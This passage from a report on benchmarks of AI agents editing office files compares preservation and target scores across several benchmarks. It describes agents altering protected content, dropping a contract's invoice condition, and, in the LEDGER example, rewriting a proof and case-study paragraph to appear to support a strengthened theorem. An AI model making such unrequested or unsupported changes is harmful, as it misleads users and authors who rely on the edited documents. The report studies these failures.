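On Medium tasks, files with good target scores were again sometimes damaged. Of the 45 WorkBuddy outputs with a perfect target score, 8 (17.8%) failed the strict test, as did 5 of Codex's 49 (10.2%). In the first Medium task, WorkBuddy scored 100 for the target and 40 for preservation, but still received 85 overall. Doubao's records don't include separate target and preservation scores.

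These percentages leave out files that had faults in both the target and the protected content. Wu and Wu's totals allow a fuller breakdown of the rejected outputs:

| Rejected Medium outputs | WorkBuddy | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Target complete, preservation check failed | 8 | 5 |
| Target incomplete, all preservation checks passed | 11 | 17 |
| Faults in both | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 26 |

Preservation checks failed in 22 of WorkBuddy's 70 outputs (31%) and 9 of Codex's (13%), adding the first and third rows. These are probably the benchmark's most useful measure of how often an edit disturbs something else. They may be too high, particularly for WorkBuddy, because they include structural checks that a renumbered style could fail. The operator reported such renumbering in the last 20 Medium tasks, a group of reports on different business sectors, and WorkBuddy passed only 5 of those.

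Task OBM-062 belongs to that group, but the error in WorkBuddy's output was unrelated to style IDs. The edit gave the right payment deadline, 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition requiring a compliant invoice. WorkBuddy left out the condition in both places where the deadline appeared, a paragraph and a table.

Under the new wording, a buyer might have to pay 30 days after accepting the goods even if the supplier's invoice was wrong or had never arrived. The omission is also easy to miss, because a search for "30 days" would find the right deadline in both the paragraph and the table, which would make the edit look thorough.

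Comparing only the paragraphs outside the target wouldn't have revealed the loss either, because the condition was in the passage that the agent had to rewrite. Wu and Wu's program detected the loss by comparing that passage with the expected text. WorkBuddy scored 0 on the task, although the new deadline was in the file. Doubao and Codex also failed, scoring 25 each, but Wu and Wu don't describe what went wrong in those versions.

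Some Medium failures were cases of under-editing instead. Task OBM-058 changed a rule about flights so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late. WorkBuddy stated the new rule correctly but still listed a flight delayed by 15 minutes as on time, in both the summary and the timeline. A comparison with the original would not flag this error, because the text that should have changed stayed the same. None of the three products passed this task.

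### Correct edits that the program rejected

Comparing an output with an expected answer can also penalise a correct edit. In task OBM-037, Codex put California's January total into a chart as 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, which exactly matches the approved figure of 20,075,477. The reference answer was rounded to 20.0755 million, which is 23 megawatt-hours too high. The relative difference is about one in a million, but the program allowed only one in a hundred million, so it rejected the more accurate figure. Codex failed no other check on the task, so accepting the figure would raise its Medium total from 44 to 45.

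In another task, on flight delays, Codex's slide notes gave the right numerator, denominator and percentage and explained that these figures excluded four cancelled flights. The program searched for a particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded" and didn't find it. Codex failed other checks on this task, so it would not have passed even if the program had accepted its wording.

Both are errors in checking whether the agent made the requested change, so they don't inflate the counts of damaged protected content. They do show that some rejections were wrong, but nobody knows how many. Wu and Wu chose these cases for inspection because they looked informative, so an error rate can't be estimated from them.

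People would have to judge a random sample of outputs to check the program's verdicts. Wu and Wu propose that two qualified reviewers examine 72 outcomes without seeing the product names or the verdicts. The sample would include accepted files, because the program may have passed files with damage it didn't check for. Nobody has carried out this study. Until someone does, a strict pass means only that a file satisfied the program, and a client or manager might be more or less lenient.

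### Hard: why no output passed

WorkBuddy returned a readable set of three files for 46 of the 50 Hard tasks, Doubao for all 50 and Codex for 49. None of these 145 sets got a strict pass.

None of the 145 sets had a perfect target score, so target failures alone would have produced the same zero. The zero therefore doesn't prove that agents always damage large files. The mean target score was 41.3 for WorkBuddy's delivered files; over all 50 tasks, it was 35.1 for Doubao and 43.8 for Codex. The agents mostly did less than half of the requested work, measured by the weight of the checks.

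A strict pass is also harder to get when there are more checks. Sets delivered by Doubao or Codex had to pass between 34 and 63 checks. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one (an invented rate), it would pass all 34 about 17% of the time and all 63 about 4% of the time. A strict pass on a Hard task therefore requires much more consistency than one on an Easy task.

The preservation checks are more informative here than the pass rate. This table counts the delivered sets in which each check failed:

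| Content outside the target | WorkBuddy (46 sets) | Doubao (50 sets) | Codex (49 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document text | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| Spreadsheet cells and formulas | 33 | 44 | 35 |
| Presentation notes | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Presentation text | 20 | 26 | 30 |

The same set can appear in several rows. Codex failed the check on document text in every set it delivered, but the check can be passed, at least by files made by people who knew the checks. The program accepted all 50 reference solutions.

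These counts don't measure how severe the damage was. An agent that altered one sentence in a 90-page document and one that rewrote whole pages would each add one to the table. The mean preservation scores, between 73 and 83, suggest that most protected content survived, but returning the files untouched would have scored 100.

WorkBuddy came closest to passing on a task from the retail or company workspaces, where it scored 90. It put the approved French sales figure of 43,600 into the workbook and the chart, but failed a check on a review note and several checks on content outside the target. Wu and Wu point out that the note existed and that failing the check doesn't prove its content was wrong.

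### Damage as a deduction

Other benchmarks subtract points for damage instead of comparing all the protected content with the original. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 longer office tasks, which took people an average of 2.3 hours each. Each output must first pass a usability test, and it scores zero if the file does not open, cannot be edited or is badly corrupted.

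A usable file then earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each completed requirement, depending on its difficulty. It loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each listed kind of damage, depending on how hard it would be to repair. Examples include changes to content that should have stayed the same, missing sections, and editable text turned into an image. The final score is the total divided by the most points the file could earn, with negative totals counted as zero.

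Suppose a task offers 20 points. An agent that earns 16 and causes damage that carries a 5-point deduction scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. An agent that earns 4 and causes the same damage scores zero, as if it had returned a file that wouldn't open. This scoring reflects the user's repair work better than OfficeEditBench's fixed 10 points on Easy tasks. But the test can only deduct points for damage that somebody thought to list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no list of possible failures can be complete, so they don't let a score fall below zero.

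The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.9 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for people. The human score uses the better-scoring submission for each task, and every submission had to satisfy a senior expert before it counted. Even so, 29% of these human results scored zero. The experts may have missed real faults because they couldn't check every detail. The automated scoring may also be much harsher than an ordinary reader would be. OfficeEditBench still lacks the step that Zhou and colleagues took of comparing the program's verdicts with those of experts, item by item, and revising the checks where they disagreed.

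The three models whose rates Zhou and colleagues discuss scored zero on between 38% and 51% of tasks. A zero can mean an unusable file, no useful work, or damage that cancelled out the useful work. The published scores don't separate these, so the benchmark provides no rate of unrequested changes to compare with the 31% and 13% from OfficeEditBench's Medium tasks.

*PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 tasks on 12 PowerPoint decks. It scores critical requirements, such as adding the requested text box, separately from secondary ones, such as consistent formatting and no unnecessary changes. When a task has both kinds, the score is the average on the critical requirements minus 0.3 times the shortfall on the secondary ones, with a minimum of zero.

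If an agent met every critical requirement but failed one of three equally weighted secondary checks by altering another slide, it would score 1 − 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.9. By coincidence, the deliberately altered files in OfficeEditBench also scored 90%. Gandhi and colleagues count a task as a success only if the score is exactly 1, so this output would fail in both benchmarks.

The best agent that worked on screen, running Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 45% of the tasks. Another agent with the same model edited the files through code and succeeded on 62%. People succeeded on 80%. As in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, these figures count both incomplete work and unnecessary changes as failures, without separating them. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

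The agent that used code had instructions to make only the requested changes, compare its output with the original and correct any differences outside the task, with up to three retries. These instructions may have contributed to its lead, but the experiment can't show how much because the two agents also edited the files in different ways.

Gandhi and colleagues checked their scoring against human judgment. For each of 30 tasks, annotators produced two to four versions, ranging from no progress to perfect completion, and the program scored them. The program's rankings agreed well with the annotators', with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). The program gave full marks to 89% of the versions that the annotators considered perfect. Some of the others deserved their lower scores because an annotator had accidentally changed the wrong slide and hadn't noticed.

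## WordInferBench and WordEval: edits to one object in a Word document

OfficeEditBench may have failed several Word files because of renumbered style IDs, which readers would not see. Two benchmarks from November 2026 largely avoid this problem by opening each edited file in Word and reading its contents there. Both test small edits. WordInferBench has 280 tasks, each a formatting change to one object, such as a paragraph, table or chart, in a real document from the web. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 642 cases that use documents generated for the benchmark, and most need only a single Word command.

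Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best in both benchmarks, though with different models. In WordInferBench, about one in ten of its results failed the check on content outside the target. In WordEval, Park and colleagues attributed only five of its 642 results to misplaced or unrequested changes. At least part of that gap comes from the benchmarks' different methods of detecting damage.

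### Checking a file through Word

An object model is the set of objects through which other software can read and control an application. Microsoft's *Word object model overview* describes hundreds of these objects in a hierarchy, with the Word application at the top and the open document below it. A Range object covers the text between two character positions. A checking program can read the font, size and spacing of the Range that covers clause 7.2 of the supply contract, then do the same for every other clause.

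Word calculates these values from the file, much as it does when it displays the page. For example, the XML of a numbered clause usually doesn't contain the characters "7.2". It only places the paragraph at a certain level of a list, and Word calculates the number. The object model gives the checker this number, so the checker would detect a change from 7.2 to 7.3. Styles appear by name, so a renumbered ID makes no difference as long as the paragraph still has the same style.

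A check that reads formatting one paragraph at a time can still miss a change. According to Microsoft, Word's Bold property can be true, false or a third value that means the text is only partly bold. Suppose clause 7.2 contains two bold defined terms and an edit removes the bold from one of them. The paragraph has the third value both before and after the edit, so a checker would have to read smaller stretches of text to find the difference.

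The object model can also differ from the saved file. In some of WordEval's picture tasks, Word reported the requested effect, but the file lacked the image layer that Word normally writes for it. For some commands, Park and colleagues therefore also inspect the saved XML.

To compare the checker with human judgment, three people opened agents' edited documents beside the originals and decided whether each edit was correct, without seeing the checker's verdict. Their instructions were to fail a file if the agent had destroyed other content. By majority vote, they accepted 167 of the 258 valid documents and rejected 91. The table compares these verdicts with those of four automatic methods.

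| Method | Bad files accepted (of 91) | Good files rejected (of 167) |
|---|---|---|
| Word's object model | 5 | 28 |
| Page images, similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 | 27 |
| Page images, similarity of at least 0.999 | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge, with tools for analysing documents | 11 | 20 |

The page-image method compares the agent's document with a reference answer, and a score of 1 means that the two look identical. At the looser threshold it accepted nearly half of the bad files. (Word's own document comparison, which Park and colleagues also tried, rejected 100 of the 167 good ones.)

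The object-model checker accepted the fewest bad files of the methods in the table, but it was rather strict. Of the 114 files it rejected, most judges considered about a quarter (28) correct, so WordEval's failure rates are probably somewhat too high. The test is less informative about hidden damage, because people comparing two documents by eye can overlook a changed setting too.

Small formatting changes are also hard for models to see. For each of WordInferBench's 280 documents, Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of up to three pages that differed between the original and the reference answer, and asked it to pick the changed attributes from a list of 81. About 74% of its picks were right, but it found only 35% of the changes, often missing those to line spacing, paragraph spacing and fonts. An agent that checks its work only by looking at the rendered page would probably miss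 many unrequested changes of this sort.

### WordInferBench: one edit, three wordings

Every task in WordInferBench comes in three versions. If clause 7.2 of a contract is in the wrong font and has too much space below it, the *descriptive* instruction lists each change, such as 11-point Calibri and 6 points of space after the paragraph. The *referential* instruction is to make clause 7.2 match clause 7.1. The *inferential* instruction is to review the document and format clause 7.2 appropriately. The right formatting always exists somewhere in the document, so the agent can work it out even from the inferential version.

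Ding and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a command-line agent. Each had one attempt and ten minutes per instruction, and could use Word, Python and PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. They prompted the agent to copy the document and carry out the instruction on the copy, but did not tell it to leave the rest of the document unchanged.

The target and the rest of the document get separate scores. The target passes if every attribute that had to change has the right value. Preservation passes only if the checker finds no difference in any other object it covers. In the contract, the checker would leave out clause 7.2 and compare the remaining clauses, the tables, the header and so on with the original.

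| System | Preserved: descriptive | Preserved: referential | Preserved: inferential | Preserved: all wordings | Target correct: all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 92.1% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 60.2% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 91.8% | 86.4% | 92.5% | 90.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 92.1% | 88.6% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 43.8% |
| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 84.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% | 31.5% |
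| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 65.4% | 52.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 41.5% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 54.6% | 51.8% | 60.7% | 55.7% | 32.3% |

Each wording has 280 tasks, so figures for all three wordings combined cover 840 results. With inferential instructions, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 failed the preservation check on 29 of 280 tasks. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, preserved the rest of the document almost as often as Opus 4.6 but edited far fewer targets correctly.

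Ding and colleagues found three common kinds of damage. Some agents altered text, although every task asked only for formatting. Some let the new formatting spread to unrelated objects, which can happen when an agent changes a shared style instead of one paragraph. Others changed the structure of objects outside the target, which would happen if an agent added a row to a table while formatting the paragraph above it. Ding and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurred, and the preservation score doesn't distinguish one altered space from a rewritten page.

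The two Codex systems did much worse than the others. GPT-5.5 failed the preservation check on 313 of 840 results, and GPT-5.4 on 372. But the rates use all 280 tasks as the denominator, so a document that was missing or that the checker couldn't read apparently counts as a failure to preserve content. In the 19 tasks that tested table cell margins, for example, the six systems should have produced 342 documents, but Ding and colleagues could score only 297.

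WordEval gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. In that benchmark, Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 delivered no file or an invalid one in 18.4% of cases. If GPT-5.5 did so equally often in WordInferBench, that would account for about half of its 37% failure rate, and the remaining 19% or so would still be about twice the rate for Opus 4.6. This is only a guess, because the model and the tasks were different.

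Separate scores also don't show how many files were right in every respect, which is the figure that would matter most to a user. With inferential instructions, Opus 4.6 got the target right in 114 of the 280 tasks and preserved everything else in 251, so between 85 and 114 files (30% to 41%) passed both tests.

Nine crowdworkers did the same tasks in Word, with no time limit. Three workers attempted each version of each task, taking about six minutes on average. They got 76.9% of the individual attributes right but got the whole target right only 42.5% of the time, mostly because they overlooked an attribute or two. Opus 4.6 got nearly the same share of attributes right (76.4%) but completed more targets. Ding and colleagues publish preservation rates only for the agents, so readers can't tell whether a person would have changed something else less often than one time in ten.

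### Did vaguer instructions cause more damage?

Agents did not consistently make more unrequested changes when their instructions were vaguer. Averaged over the six systems, the preservation check failed on 19.9% of descriptive tasks, 24.2% of referential tasks and 19.2% of inferential tasks. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse at each step as the wording became vaguer, but both Codex systems did best with the vaguest wording, and Kimi K2.6 hardly changed.

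The target scores followed quite a different pattern. Opus 4.6 completed 62.9% of targets with descriptive instructions and 77.1% with referential ones, but only 40.7% with inferential ones. All three wordings tell the agent which object to change, but the inferential ones are vague about the formatting it should have. When GPT-5.5 only had to choose an object in the document whose formatting it could copy, it chose a suitable one 81.2% of the time. A wrong choice would give clause 7.2 the wrong font without affecting any other clause.

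The comparison may also understate the risk of vague instructions. On average, the six systems set 69% of the required attributes correctly when the instruction listed them, but only 42% when they had to infer them. An agent that gives up on an edit, or makes only half of it, has fewer chances to damage anything. Vague instructions could therefore make each attempted change riskier while reducing the number of changes, and the published totals can't rule this out.

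The middle wording caused the most damage for three of the six systems, most clearly for GPT-5.5. Perhaps an agent that has to make clause 7.2 match clause 7.1 sometimes edits 7.1 as well, or changes a style that both use. Nobody has tested this explanation. With only one run per instruction, some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

WordInferBench always specifies the scope of the edit, so none of this covers vague requests such as "tidy up the payment section", where the agent has to decide what to change.

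### WordEval: 642 Word commands

WordEval's 642 cases are based on the commands on Word's ribbon. Of these, 546 test a single edit, such as making the word "Target" bold or spacing three rectangles evenly across the page. The single-edit cases cover 231 commands, many with several settings. The other 96 combine two or more edits in one request, such as inserting a chart and then adding labels to its bars.

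For each case, Park and colleagues listed the properties that the finished file must have. Some concern the target of the edit, and others are preservation checks that depend on the type of edit. For bold text, the preservation checks can include the wording and formatting of the other text and the number of paragraphs. For a table, they can include its dimensions and the contents of the other cells. A case passes WordEval only if every check passes, but the checks cover only the properties that Park and colleagues thought relevant.

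| System | Single edits (546) | Combined edits (96) | All cases (642) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 67.6% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| OpenCode (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 57.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| ZCode (GLM-5.2) | 58.2% | 39.6% | 55.5% |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 54.9% | 40.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3.8-27B) | 50.4% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
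| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3) | 47.3% | 29.2% | 44.5% |
| Mean of three people | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |

The three people scored 78.8%, 81.3% and 88.3% overall, and the best narrowly beat Opus 5. They first worked from memory and Word's menus. They could then try again with web searches or an AI model that explained the steps, though only the person could edit the file. Park and colleagues scored the final version. On combined edits, Opus 5 beat all three people, the best of whom scored 78.1%.

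A low pass rate here can reflect missing files rather than damaged documents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was limited to 50 steps and ten minutes per case, delivered no file in 41.7% of cases. It passed 56.5%, so only about 11 of the files it delivered were invalid or wrong in any way. Nearly all the delivered files were correct, perhaps because it finished mainly the easier cases.

In the combined cases, one edit may also spoil another. Some of these cases combine edits that affect each other through the page layout, such as wrapping text around a shape and then moving the shape to the top of the page. Across the eight systems, 28% of the edits that a system had got right when tested alone failed in these combinations, compared with 5% to 9% in the other kinds of combination. A later step may have undone an earlier one, or the agent may have left something out. The checks record only the final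 state, so they can't distinguish between the two.

### The 59 incorrect files from Opus 5

Claude Code with Opus 5 failed 83 of the 642 cases. It delivered no file in 24 of them, and in the other 59 it returned a valid document that failed at least one check. Park and colleagues examined all 59 and gave each a single label.

| Type of error | Files | Share of the 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Property has the wrong value | 23 | 39.0% |
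| Wrong structure | 20 | 33.9% |
| Missing element | 7 | 11.9% |
| Off-target change | 4 | 6.8% |
| Wrong content | 4 | 6.8% |
| Unrequested change | 1 | 1.7% |

The most common error was a wrong setting on the requested object, such as the wrong kind of shadow or footnotes numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of a, b, c. Some errors would be invisible on the page. For example, in the formulas sin x and ln x, Opus 5 inserted a hidden character that mathematical software uses to mark a function, and the formulas looked the same.

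An *off-target change* is the requested change made to the wrong thing. For example, one task asked for a fill colour on the text in a SmartArt diagram (a ready-made graphic in Word), and Opus 5 coloured the shape around the text instead. Park and colleagues seem to use *unrequested change* to mean an extra change that the task didn't call for.

After an off-target change, the shape has a new colour and the text still has the old one, so the agent has both over-edited and under-edited. An extra change can accompany an otherwise perfect edit, which makes it easier to overlook. Both kinds alter protected content, so they count as unrequested changes under this reference's definition. Together they make up five of the 642 cases (0.8%).

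Five is probably an undercount. Each file has only one label, so a file with the wrong shadow and a stray change elsewhere might be labeled only for the shadow. The 559 files that passed may also contain changes that the checks didn't cover.

### One in ten or one in 130

Some of the difference between the two rates comes from the documents. WordEval's are short and simple by design, and a page with three rectangles and little else gives an agent little to damage. Real documents have headers, nested tables, and old styles and numbering, and an edit to any shared part can change other parts of the document.

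WordInferBench compares every object that its checker supports, so an accidental change almost anywhere in the document can lower the score. WordEval checks only the properties listed for each case. If an agent made "Target" bold and also altered the page header, WordInferBench would probably count the header change. WordEval's usual checks for bold text, which cover the other text and the number of paragraphs, might miss it.

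Different counting rules add to the gap. WordEval counts missing files separately from damaged ones, while WordInferBench apparently counts them as preservation failures. If WordEval did the same, the 24 missing files from Opus 5 would raise its total from 5 to 29 (from 0.8% to 4.5% of cases).

Opus 5 is also newer than Opus 4.6 and may well be more careful, but these results can't show by how much. GLM-5.2 is the only model that appears in both benchmarks, but it ran in Claude Code in one and in ZCode in the other. Park and colleagues also sorted the incorrect files by type only for Opus 5, so GLM-5.2 doesn't have a damage rate on both benchmarks. Running Opus 5 on the 280 real documents would be the simplest way to measure the difference between the two Opus models.

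WordInferBench's figure is a better guide than WordEval's for someone editing a real contract, because WordInferBench uses real documents and checks more of each file. A rate of one in ten is a reasonable estimate for Opus 4.6 on small formatting edits. Newer models may do better, and telling the agent to leave everything else alone might also help. WordEval is more useful for finding out which commands an agent can handle. Across the eight systems, the average pass rate was highest for tables, at 83.2%, and lowest for pictures, at 44.9%.

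### What people usually ask for

Neither benchmark reflects how often people make each kind of request. WordEval deliberately covers a wide range of commands without weighting them by how common they are. It also leaves out copying, pasting and undoing. According to Microsoft's *No Distaste for Paste (Why the UI, Part 7)*, Paste made up more than 11% of all commands in Word 2003, and Paste, Save, Copy, Undo and Bold together made up about 32%. Those figures are old and describe people working by hand. An agent has less need of the clipboard, but it may well have to move a clause, and neither benchmark measures how such a move affects the surrounding text.

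People seem to ask AI assistants for help with words more than with formatting. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The sample excludes commands given directly within a document, where formatting requests may be more common.

WordInferBench contains only formatting tasks, and WordEval excludes automatic rewriting and proofreading. When every task is about fonts, shapes and tables, any changed wording outside the target is a mistake, and a program can find it by comparing the text. A request to reword clause 7.2 would be harder to check, because the agent has to change some of the words and keep the meaning of the rest. Neither benchmark can measure how often an agent would drop a condition while rewording, as WorkBuddy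 did with the compliant invoice.

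## EditPropBench: one changed fact in a scientific manuscript

Changing a fact is more likely than changing a font to require edits elsewhere, because other sentences may depend on the fact without repeating it. For example, if a paper's collection of 215 documents is described as "medium-scale" and the author cuts the collection to 80, an agent that changes only the number leaves the paper inconsistent.

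EditPropBench (Kruthof, May 2026) tests how well models find and make these further changes. The strongest model updated every sentence that repeated the old number but missed about 30% of the subtler consequences. The benchmark also defines a measure of damage to unrelated sentences, but Kruthof reports no damage rate for any model.

### From 215 documents to 80

In one test item, the manuscript describes a fictional benchmark called ManuscriptRippleBench. The requested edit changes its document count from 215 to 80, which also changes its size label from medium-scale to small-scale. Kruthof uses three labels for sentences. Here, *direct target* applies to sentences that state the count, *required update* to those that depend on it, and *protected* to those that are unrelated to it.

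The required updates vary a good deal in how hard they are to find:

| Kind of required update | How it refers to the fact | Example | Sentences in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number mention | Repeats the value | "215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
| Literal qualifier | Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 |
| Implicit | Uses a paraphrase from a short fixed list | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
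| Free-form | Uses any other paraphrase | "a few hundred items" | 274 |

Searching for "215" would find mentions of the number, and a table of synonyms would find the standard labels. Neither would find "a few hundred items", which is plainly wrong for a collection of 80. The manuscript also describes the benchmark as "neither tiny nor sprawling". EditPropBench counts that sentence as a required update because it paraphrases "medium-scale", although some authors might keep it for 80 documents.

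### Three measures

*Local Edit Success* is the share of direct targets that the model updates correctly. *Edit-Ripple Adherence* is the share of required updates that it makes correctly, and *Collateral Damage Rate* is the share of protected sentences that it damages. Suppose a manuscript has one direct target, four required updates and 50 protected sentences. Three possible edits would score as follows:

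| Edit | Local Edit Success | Edit-Ripple Adherence | Collateral Damage Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the direct target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Also makes two of the four required updates | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Makes all four, but damages two unrelated sentences | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

An agent told to "change nothing else" would aim for the top row. A comparison with the original would find one changed sentence and no damage, so the edit would look perfect. A simple program that Kruthof ran under this rule scored 0.041 for adherence across all kinds of required update. Find-and-replace scored 0.750, mainly because many dependent sentences repeat the number.

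These measures can still miss damage inside a sentence that has to change. In the example, the sentence with "a few hundred items" also includes a warning that larger systems will need additional benchmarks. If a model corrected the size but dropped the warning, the sentence would probably count as a successful update, because the scoring checks whether it now expresses the new fact. Collateral Damage Rate wouldn't record the loss, since the sentence isn't protected. An agent in OfficeEditBench made the same kind of error when it dropped the invoice condition while correcting a deadline.

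### How the benchmark works

Kruthof generated the manuscripts because real papers don't come with a list of which sentences depend on which facts. A program wrote each one from a *fact graph*, a network that links facts to one another and to the sentences that rely on them. GPT-5 mini then reworded the sentences to sound more natural. The benchmark has 122 items based on 89 manuscripts, with 1,907 required updates, about 16 per item.

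Kruthof had GPT-5 mini search for such dependencies in 199 real papers from April 2026 that present benchmarks or datasets for language processing. In 74 of them (37.2%), it found at least one descriptive claim that depended on a number, such as calling a dataset "large-scale". Such dependencies therefore seem common in this kind of paper, though models may do better or worse on real papers than on generated ones.

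A program scores the edits first, accepting a required update if the sentence contains the new value, or a listed equivalent, and no longer contains the old one. If the program finds a fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the sentence in three separate calls. Of the best model's 325 successes on hard sentences, 295 depended on Sonnet's judgment. An outside annotator mostly agreed with Sonnet about whether hard sentences now stated the new fact (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

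The outside annotator and Kruthof agreed much less on which sentences should have changed at all, doing no better than chance (a kappa of −0.04 over 64 sentences). This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because kappa can be close to zero even when two people mostly agree, if nearly all their answers fall in one category. But some of the "missed" consequences may be sentences with phrases like "neither tiny nor sprawling", which a careful author could leave alone.

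### Results on the hard sentences

Kruthof focuses on 461 hard sentences, which are the 442 implicit and free-form ones plus 19 that the edit should remove. Five models each returned the whole revised manuscript. Their adherence on the hard sentences ranged from 0.148 to 0.705, so the weakest model missed about six in seven.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, but in 111 of the 461 cases it left the old meaning in place, often by returning the sentence unchanged. It also correctly removed 17 sentences, but the scoring program doesn't count deletions as successes. Counting them would raise its score to about 0.74.

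Kruthof also asked Opus 4.7 to write a short plan before returning the manuscript. Its adherence on the hard sentences fell from 0.705 to 0.555:

| Kind of required update | Sentences | Correct without a plan | Correct with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number mention | 1,239 | 1,239 | 1,232 |
| Literal qualifier | 226 | 225 | 222 |
| Implicit | 168 | 122 | 101 |
| Free-form | 274 | 192 | 141 |

With a plan, Opus failed on 106 implicit and free-form sentences that it had updated correctly without one, and correctly updated only 34 that it had missed. GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern. With a plan, it failed on 22.6% of the free-form sentences it had updated correctly without one, 16.8% of the implicit ones and none of the easier ones.

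Kruthof suggests that a plan may omit some of the affected sentences, make the model too cautious when it edits, or take up too much of the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. An incomplete plan seems the most natural one, because a model listing what to change would probably find the repeated numbers more easily than a phrase like "a few hundred items".

### The missing damage rate

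Collateral Damage Rate would show whether a model achieved its adherence by rewriting too much, but Kruthof doesn't report it for any of the models or the three editing methods (regeneration, patch edits and planning first). The only published figure is for a program that returned every manuscript unchanged. Its rate should have been zero but averaged 0.007 because the judge wrongly marked some unchanged text as damaged.

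Kruthof has released verdicts on individual sentences, which might be enough to calculate the missing rates. But the release leaves out the commercial models' edited manuscripts, so readers can't see the edits themselves.

Even a low rate of damage to protected sentences could matter more than the missed updates. The average item has about 3.8 hard sentences, and Opus 4.7 missed about 30% of them, or roughly one per manuscript. If a manuscript had 100 protected sentences and Opus damaged 2% of them (a hypothetical rate), the author would have to find two damaged sentences as well as the outdated one.

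The ranking of the editing methods could also change. Opus scored best when it regenerated the manuscript, the method that puts the most protected text at risk. Planning lowered adherence, but if it did so by making Opus more cautious, it may also have protected more text. An author who knows the paper well might prefer that, but couldn't tell from the published results whether planning had this effect.

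A second version of the benchmark includes the easier sentences in its overall score. In this version, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adherence of 0.773 with patch edits, barely above find-and-replace, while GPT-5 mini reached 0.904 by returning the whole manuscript. Since each model used a different method, the difference could come from the model or the method. Damage rates are missing for this version too.

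*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence about damage to real papers. It studies how rewording affects programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. In a pilot, none of the 28 generated rewrites of whole papers preserved all the claims. The rewrites changed cautious wording, qualifications about what was new, and whether something was presented as an aim or an achievement.

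These requests were for rewrites, so they don't provide a damage rate for changing one fact. Even a fairly careful model would have trouble rewriting many paragraphs without failing a check. When Yang and Wang asked for rewrites of single paragraphs, about 70% passed the automatic checks. If ten paragraphs each had an independent 70% chance of passing, all ten would pass only about 3% of the time. The pilot is more useful for showing what to look for, since losing a "may" or "to our knowledge" can change a claim without changing any number.

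The same study also found that a model can miss the consequences of its own edits. Yang and Wang had a model remove passages reporting a particular result, then inspected 20 of the deletions that had passed the automatic checks. Six were faulty, with problems such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched the text.

### LEDGER: following the links between passages

One way to find more of these consequences is to map the document before editing it. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that splits a document into sections, paragraphs, figures, tables and equations, then records four kinds of link between them:

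- An explicit reference, such as "see Theorem 2".
- A dependency, where a passage makes no sense without an earlier one. For example, "this bound" needs the passage that states the bound.
- Containment, such as a paragraph within a section.
- Similarity of topic, based on a numerical comparison of short summaries.

When a request arrives, LEDGER finds the target and follows its links in both directions. It prioritizes explicit references, then dependencies, containment and similarity, and gives the model as many linked passages as fit within a limit, normally 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks for broken references, changed terms and passages whose meanings have diverged, then updates the map.

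Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a 10,000-token paper on hotel room pricing. The request is to strengthen Theorem 2, which limits how far a pricing method can fall short of the best possible result. The limit changes from O(log n), which grows slowly with the number of periods n, to O(1), which stays below a fixed value. LEDGER retrieves about 1,200 tokens, including paragraphs that mention "the optimality guarantee" and "our main theorem" without giving the theorem's number. The agent then replaces seven passages in four sections.

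The example also shows a danger in making the whole paper consistent. The agent replaces the argument in the proof outline to support the stronger limit, and changes a paragraph about a case study so that the data appear to confirm it. The paper is now consistent, but nothing in the procedure checks that the new argument is valid or that the data support the stronger claim. These changes are arguably within the scope of the request, which asked for consistency, but an author would want to know about them before submitting the paper.

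The benchmark for LEDGER has 1,900 test cases on generated documents of 5,000 to 100,000 tokens. They include changing a definition, updating a caption and moving a section, and 780 of the cases test whether the system copes with longer documents. The following averages are for six models, which edited either with the full document as context or with the passages that LEDGER chose:

| Measure | Full document | LEDGER |
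|---|---|---|
| Consistency of references, terms and related passages | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Valid references | 64.3% | 76.7% |
| Edit quality | 67.1% | 77.1% |
| Passed every criterion | 41.0% | 78.1% |

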